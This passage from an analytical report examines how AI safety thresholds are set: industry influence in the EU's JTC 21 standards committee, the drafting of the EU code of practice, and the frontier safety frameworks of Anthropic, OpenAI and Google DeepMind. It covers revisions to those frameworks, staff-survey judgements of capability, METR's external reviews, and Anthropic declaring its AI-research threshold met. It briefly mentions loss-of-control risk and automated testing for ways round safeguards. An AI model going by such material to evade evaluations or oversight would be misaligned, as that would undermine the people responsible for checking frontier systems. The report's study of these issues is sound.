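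Some of the Observatory's other evidence is weaker because it would show little about a clause in a standard. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, but a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position. Microsoft also co-hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, as the AI Act was about to pass. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns to host and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath.

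Civil society groups can rarely supply a drafter. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with seven people who had worked on standards, most of them from JTC 21. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents the trade unions there, estimated that the work takes two to ten hours a month for each standard, over two to five years. JTC 21 has had several dozen items in progress. Following thirty of them at ten hours each would take 300 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. Members who miss meetings also lose credibility and, in some national bodies, their good standing.

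The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. According to the Commission, the consumer group, ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000. That money has to cover all their standards work, not only AI. The four organisations have no vote in the committee, but they hold some useful posts. The small-business organisation convenes the working group responsible for the risk-management standard, and a trade unionist leads the task group on inclusiveness.

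Two of Galvagna's cases concern numerical limits, which makes them more relevant to pause thresholds than the membership figures are. One was an international standard on how hot the surface of a household appliance may get. ANEC had gathered evidence from specialists at burns hospitals that the industry's usual temperatures at the time were unsafe. Industry representatives preferred to write those temperatures into the standard, which ANEC attributed to the higher cost of thicker or different materials. The other was a European standard that included requirements for the colour contrast of lift buttons. The drafters came mainly from the five dominant lift manufacturers, and the contrast they chose was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission refused to cite this standard in the Official Journal, so it never gained legal force.

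Both accounts come from Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, who was on the losing side in the committee, and Galvagna did not hear from the manufacturers. But the pattern is plausible, because the cheapest number for companies to agree on is one they already meet. A committee of frontier developers would have a similar reason to choose a cut-off that none of their current models reaches.

Companies have only limited control over the text, however. David Filip of Huawei, another of Galvagna's interviewees, said that even industry experts are lucky to see one to three lines of their own in a finished standard. Galvagna conducted her interviews in spring 2022, before the Commission had made its formal request, and most of the experts she approached declined. Her findings are therefore more useful for describing the obstacles than for measuring whose views prevail.

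She also found that the JTC 21 experts she interviewed were generally unwilling to write standards that involve political judgement, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, because they did not think they had the legitimacy to decide. Their standards prescribe procedures and documents instead. The committee's former chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, likewise told the Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. If neither the law nor the standard sets a numerical threshold, the company that makes the product has to choose one, even if no developer on the committee asked for that control.

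Opinions differ on whether a better-balanced committee would be enough. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE defends the present system in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), arguing that keeping standards work separate from legislation has let industry-led standards keep pace with innovation. JTC 21 missed its deadlines, which counts against that argument. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, think the system works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety. According to the University of Birmingham's summary of their report, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they would have the Commission preside over standards in which the interests of providers and the public directly conflict. A cut-off for dangerous capabilities would be one of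 those standards, although it also concerns health and safety.

### A text that industry wanted and did not get

The clearest drafting record from JTC 21 concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give international standards priority where they meet European legal requirements, and in late 2024 more than a third of the standards in progress at JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee, American technology companies pushed hard for 42001 to become the European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 at the international level and was also the editor for that item at JTC 21.

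The international text favoured companies because it defined risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The same expert said this definition would have allowed a company to balance harm to people's rights against its own profit. Nobody had challenged it at the international level.

JTC 21 members objected, and the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. They eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission ruled separately that 42001 could not meet the Act's requirement. European members wrote a new draft, but it did not win enough votes in a consultation that ended in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Meanwhile, CEN and CENELEC were consulting on adopting 42001 as an ordinary European standard, which would have no legal effect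 under the Act.

Here a company's employee wrote the first text and industry lobbied for it, but it failed to become the harmonised standard because its opponents could point to a definition in the AI Act that the Commission was prepared to enforce. A frontier cut-off would have much less protection. No law in force defines "substantial help to a novice", so an official would have no legal definition to check a lenient draft against. Even in the AI Act case, some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay.

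### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and requires the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. She asked the Commission 13 questions and requested documents, including a list of the members' names and affiliations.

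The Commission answered in February 2026 that it had no such list. The platform where the committee keeps its files shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems. The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the EU cites it, and that releasing minutes and working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

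It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a fair practical point, but it implies that the companies on the committee have a conflict of interest. Whether the public should be able to see that conflict is still in dispute.

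In April 2026, Anjinho wrote again, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for her staff to meet Commission officials by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means of making the standards bodies more open.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to press for more transparency, and made several suggestions. Her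 office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

The decision is about the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and suggestions are not binding. Still, it strengthens the view that public authorities can control a private committee if they want to. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026), a political science paper, similarly concludes that the Commission has a range of robust ways to influence standards bodies and their output, though using them may damage the legitimacy of European standards in general. The 42001 episode fits this account well.

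### Bodies closer to a pause threshold

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. At the time of the Observatory's report, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The Observatory could find an editor for seven of the international standards in JTC 21's plans, and six of those seven had an editor from a company. The only full breakdown of participants that the Observatory cites dates from 2004 and covers ISO standards of every kind. Industry and consultants together made up half of the participants that year, and non-governmental organisations made up 3%.

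SC 42 has not produced a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations. Its closest project, numbered 26200, is on evaluating large language models, and members had approved it by February 2026. According to ETUC, it will define testing methods and criteria for assessing performance, and is aimed at uses such as healthcare, finance and education. If the finished standard prescribed how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, developers and regulators could apply that part to dangerous capabilities too. International standards tend to take years, so it would probably come too late for the decisions now under discussion.

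The work of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is closer to pause thresholds than JTC 21's. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. A consortium supporting its work started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as well as universities and advocacy groups. Unlike JTC 21, the institute published the members' names. But its list of organisations shows even less about influence than a list of 143 people, because it doesn't identify who did the work. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which left each developer to decide how much misuse risk was acceptable.

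The Frontier Model Forum is the body closest to developers, since only companies can be members. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024. The members fund the Forum, and civil society and governments have no seats. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, with contributions from several philanthropists. That funding is useful, but it doesn't give the researchers a say in what the Forum publishes.

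In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on how its members carry out their frontier safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from April, covers testing whether a model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, assist serious cyberattacks or act autonomously in dangerous ways. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, from June, discusses how companies choose which risks to cover and how they define the thresholds. The reports describe the kinds of test the companies use, but neither sets a common cut-off score at which all of them would stop.

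A company can hardly object to a description of what it already does, and publishing one lets regulators compare practices and new developers copy the better ones. California's SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum is the most obvious place to look for them. The risk is that a court or an attorney general deciding whether a company's testing was reasonable may measure it against a text that the company helped to write. Developers have more control over the text at the Forum than at the other bodies, but outsiders have the least evidence of how they use that control, because no public record shows which member proposed which passage or what a member refused to accept.

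### The Code of Practice, draft by draft

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better documented. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025, so anyone can compare them. The code also comes closer to a pause threshold than any other official text. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the company judges the systemic risks acceptable.

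Independent chairs wrote the drafts. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and other academics. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The companies that provide general-purpose models also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory expected these companies to do most of the work. Its report discussed only the first draft and gave too little weight to the chairs, who decided what went into each version.

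| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list of risks | On an optional list | Not among the four named risks |
| AI that automates AI research | A separate risk on the main list | A capability to consider | A capability to consider |
| Outside evaluation | Expected where appropriate | Required before release, with exemptions | Required before release, with exemptions |
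| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company |

The list of risks became shorter. The final code names four that every signatory must assess: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over what they find. Civil society groups protested when discrimination moved to the optional list. The second row is more important for pause thresholds. The first draft treated the automation of AI research as a danger in itself because it could greatly accelerate development. Two years later, Amodei wants a legal speed limit for this automation, but signatories must consider it only as one of many capabilities that might lead to a named risk.

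The chairs strengthened the requirement for outside evaluation between the first draft and the third, and kept it in the final text, despite objections from Google and the trade association CCIA Europe. CCIA said compulsory outside testing went beyond the AI Act. But the exemptions are wide. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. How many evaluators qualify will depend partly on the access and pay companies offer.

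The last row did not change. Under the final code, each company defines its own "risk tiers" for the four named risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must justify the tiers, allow a safety margin, and use the best available elicitation methods, which would rule out the lax testing in the worked example above if someone checked compliance. The code therefore constrains how companies set and test for a threshold, but the company still chooses the number, and the EU's AI Office can only question it afterwards.

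Companies had accepted this arrangement in Seoul in May 2024. The chairs may have adopted it because the companies wanted it, or equally because they thought nobody in Brussels could defend a number of their own at the time. The draft history cannot settle this, because no version had anyone other than the companies setting the level. Carpenter and Moss test for capture by looking for a shift towards the industry's position, but on the most important point the text matched that position from the start.

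Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. These decisions don't establish how strict the code is, because companies differ in how they release models and in what they already do. A rule that describes one company's existing practice may be expensive for another.

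### What a matching change can prove

A seat gives a company the opportunity to influence a text, and a motive is easy to find, but a change that suits the company doesn't prove that it had influence. For example, moving discrimination to the optional list meant less work for developers, and companies had complained that the drafts required too much. But the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, and a lawyer with no stake in the outcome could have argued that much simpler systems discriminate too. Some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophic harms. When several groups favour the same change for different reasons, the new draft doesn't show which of them persuaded the chairs.

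The timing of a company's demand is limited evidence that the demand changed the text. A company that learns in a workshop what the chairs have already decided can publicly demand it and then appear to have won. A company can also influence the text without leaving any trace, if the drafters omit a strict provision because they expect the company to refuse to sign. Because the code was voluntary, the chairs had to consider possible refusals throughout the drafting.

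Better evidence would be a passage that closely matched a company's submission and that no other group had proposed, together with the drafters' notes on why they accepted it. The evidence would be stronger still if the drafters had recorded a technical objection and then dropped it without new information. JTC 21 keeps its minutes and working papers confidential. For the code, the published drafts show what changed and the chairs' introductions explain some of the changes in general terms, but neither attributes specific changes to specific participants.

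Interviews are one way to work around the missing records. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. They asked what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mostly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

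The interviewees named agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by advocacy in 13. Ten described what the researchers call academic capture, in which companies influence scholars through means such as funding and jobs, and nine described the management of information. Seven mentioned influence on the media, and seven mentioned the deference that officials show to people of high status, which is close to Kwak's theory. Of these channels, only advocacy is lobbying in the ordinary sense. The high figure for agenda-setting is consistent with what happened in Europe, where companies had more success with matters settled before the first draft than with demands to change a draft in progress.

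The sample was only seventeen experts on American policy in general, so it cannot show how often a company has altered a test or a cut-off. They reported their beliefs, which may reflect the same news stories and theories of regulatory capture. The counts also show only how many people mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Agenda-setting may lead the list because it is the most powerful channel, or only because everyone who works in AI policy has seen it happen.

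## Company records: how developers set, revise and apply their own thresholds

The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both let developers decide where to set their thresholds, so companies wrote the thresholds in use today themselves. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and all three have since rewritten theirs.

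### The three frameworks

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher threshold for replacing rare experts on novel weapons | "High": meaningful help to novices with a known threat. "Critical": enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new one | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds severe harm |
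| AI that speeds up AI research | A model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers, or progress doubles because of AI | "High": like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any AI research team |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
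| What must follow | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, and published reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A safety review before release, and possibly a hold |
| Who may change the text | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the same group | Google |

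The companies worry about similar risks but set their thresholds at different levels, most clearly for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Because progress compounds, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would raise it to 81-fold. OpenAI's upper level requires five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. DeepMind gives no multiple. If each company agreed to halt at its own threshold and all were speeding up equally, Anthropic would stop first, and OpenAI could continue until it was moving two and a half times as fast as Anthropic had been.

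However, OpenAI's threshold carries stricter consequences. OpenAI must halt development at its upper level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic must carry out a list of projects, such as research into unusually strong security, a searchable log of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. A company can more easily admit that it has crossed a threshold when it doesn't have to stop development as a result.

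Nobody outside these companies can declare a threshold met. Anthropic has the most developed internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, the trust generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board. But the board and the trust normally learn of a risk decision after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments.

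### What the revisions changed

Most of the revisions since 2024 gave the companies more room, though not all of them did.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far from the threshold | Loosened the cut-off, but put the burden of proof on the company |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests early | Tightened the scope, loosened the timing |
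| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk; allowed itself to adjust safeguards in response to a rival | Loosened |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security must withstand | Left the trigger alone, loosened the safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some internal uses | Tightened |
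| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the promise to stop regardless of what rivals do | Loosened what follows from the trigger |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic | Redefined the AI research threshold | Clarified, in ways that made it harder to meet |

The most important of these changes concerned the promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) retained the promise, opening with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

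Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite ended that unconditional promise. The company argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

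Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. To judge either case, Anthropic must know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold, and when in doubt, it may continue. The April revision clarified that the company may also pause in other circumstances, but does not commit it to do so.

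Chris Painter of METR, the non-profit evaluator, told Time magazine that Anthropic was going into triage because methods of assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The change clearly loosened the policy. Its best defence is that Anthropic might well have broken the old promise once keeping it became expensive, and by saying so in advance the company at least lets legislators know they cannot rely on that promise.

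OpenAI's April 2025 clause deals with the same competitive problem. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said this would let it respond to changes in the field without giving up protection. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision, in a footnote, since October 2024.

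The objection is that the least careful developer can then weaken everyone's safeguards, while the company that wants to relax its own decides whether the conditions hold. If several developers have such clauses, each can justify relaxing by citing the last one that did. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI could be only slightly more protective. The clause keeps the same capability threshold but weakens what OpenAI has to do on reaching it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company at the time of quietly reducing its commitments, because another part of the same revision dropped a requirement to test versions of a model that have had further training.

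The May 2025 change at Anthropic drew criticism for its timing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the company narrowed its security standard about a week before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says the threats in question mostly involve large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, so a few employees capable of stealing the model would add little to the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic will have trouble convincing outsiders because it reached this conclusion just before the stricter rule would have taken effect.

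### From a numerical cut-off to a staff survey

Anthropic initially set a numerical cut-off for one of its thresholds, which concerned whether a model could survive and spread without human help. The company tested this with a set of tasks, and a model would cross the threshold if it passed at least half of them. Passing a task meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 comparison of company policy with British government guidance by the think tank IAPS, recorded this rule and objected that it was difficult to say what it meant for risk to society.

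It helped that outsiders could see the cut-off, but the result still depended on how many attempts the testers made. A model that succeeds exactly one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Testers who stopped after ten attempts would miss about a third of the tasks on which the model's success rate was exactly at the cut-off. With thirty attempts, they would miss only 4%.

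In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, because the company had concluded that the abilities in question did not justify them. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one and a fixed test might miss new dangers or be too cautious. The same revision removed a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and another that required a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the threshold.

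These reasons are respectable, since a bad number can be worse than none. But the revision also followed a year in which Anthropic had not fully kept to its own rules. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In the worked example above, the same shortfall delayed a halt by months. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and, to its credit, disclosed all of this itself. It concluded, among other things, that the policy needed to be more flexible, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six.

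By early 2026 Anthropic was relying on its employees' opinions to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold in its policy. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Automated tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. According to the system card published with the model, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do this work. They said no, and Anthropic determined that it had not crossed the threshold. The company conceded that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

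Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if none of them says yes, as many as 17% of all the company's researchers might, at the usual 95% confidence level. It is also not obvious how many would have to say yes for the model to count as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic's researchers probably know better than anyone whether a model can do a junior colleague's job. But a yes would burden the company they work for, and many of them own part of it.

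People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey of 18 heavy users for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, the median respondent reported having become twice as productive, and the mean was above three times. A commenter on *wunan's shortform* did not believe this and pointed to an earlier METR experiment, in which 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Errors of this kind would make the model look more capable than it is, whereas a company trying to avoid a threshold would want it to look less capable, so the survey method is unreliable in both directions.

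METR raised similar objections to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, one of the periodic assessments that the new policy requires. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including a staff survey. METR (2026), reviewing the same report in May, did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the work.

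Anthropic softened the effect of its judgement that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it was dealing with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, because it found the threshold increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence.

Companies have resolved doubts about biological weapons in a similar way. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies released the products with extra protections. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) states that the model could meaningfully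 help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It adds, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

These cases show that developers will sometimes err on the side of caution when the result is a better filter, but they are weak evidence of what developers would do if caution required a halt.

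### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company had changed the definition twice that year. The February version described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling overall progress in AI capabilities. That is harder to achieve, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

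In its July revision, Anthropic decided that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect acceleration. The argument is reasonable, but the company ruled out one way of meeting the threshold a week before 15 July, the date of the models that it assessed in its next Risk Report. Under the remaining test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress that is twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

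Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first to apply the July definition. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

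Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

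Three days later METR published two documents about Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They saw internal records on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

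METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration but said it was substantially uncertain about this.

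An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so whether the threshold was met would have depended on the burden of proof. It was met if Anthropic had to show that the pace had not doubled, but not if someone had to show that the pace had at least doubled. The policy leaves that decision to Anthropic, so the company could have defended either answer with the same data.

METR's researchers did not all read the evidence the same way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought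 after reading the later assessment that the threshold looked already crossed. She was considering more recent evidence, so the two views may be compatible.

Outsiders could not settle the question because they could not see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, including forecasts for future models and an analysis of what might hold progress back. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

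Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing the details could speed up the development that the threshold is meant to detect. METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made, say whether its findings depended on them, and share its main conclusions, which was much better than a secret assessment. Still, Anthropic controlled which evidence reached the public, and readers had to trust METR's judgement where they could not check it. Giving an outside evaluator this kind of access, which embedded evaluators would have permanently, does not by itself solve that problem.

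The next two documents seemed to contradict each other. On 9 November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, said the company did not think the model had met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 10 November the company amended its prospectus again and said it had determined that the threshold had been met. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

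Both statements can be true, because the definition covers expected as well as observed progress. Including expectations is sensible because benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would always be late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company does not publish. Zinner points out that the filing did not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and he found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

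In this case Anthropic declared that its own threshold had been met, although the evidence would also have let it say the opposite. That counts against the simplest prediction of the capture theories, that a company that controls the measurement will always find a reason to delay such a declaration. Candour is only one possible explanation. American securities law makes a company liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, and Anthropic was about to sell new shares worth roughly $56 billion to $62.5 billion at the proposed price. Investors might also regard research that speeds itself up as a reason to buy, and the declaration did not require the company to stop anything.

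### What followed

Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to its list of projects, one of which it had already finished. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It judged the system by comparing the results with those from its bug bounties, which pay outside participants for reporting weaknesses.

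It is unclear whether Anthropic's duty to obtain an outside review applies yet. A review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. The company had said it was meeting the threshold through expected progress, but its newest released model had not met it. METR had nevertheless already reviewed the August report. One of the two promises to delay covers a model that is about to exist, but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

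The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrolled AI, and its chair Max Tegmark responded to the declaration by condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). They complained that the company had acknowledged the danger but was continuing.

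Twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented these actions as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he was proposing. The threshold may have influenced the decision, but the policy did not require it, and the company could have met the threshold in November and released its next model in December.

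## Two rival measures: OpenAI's pretraining loss and Anthropic's capability index

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published rival ideas about what the industry should measure to decide when to slow down. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and used a capability index to show it. Based on the published figures, a limit on one measure can stop a model that a limit on the other would allow.

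### How pretraining loss works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Most developers then train the resulting base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining loss measures only the base model.

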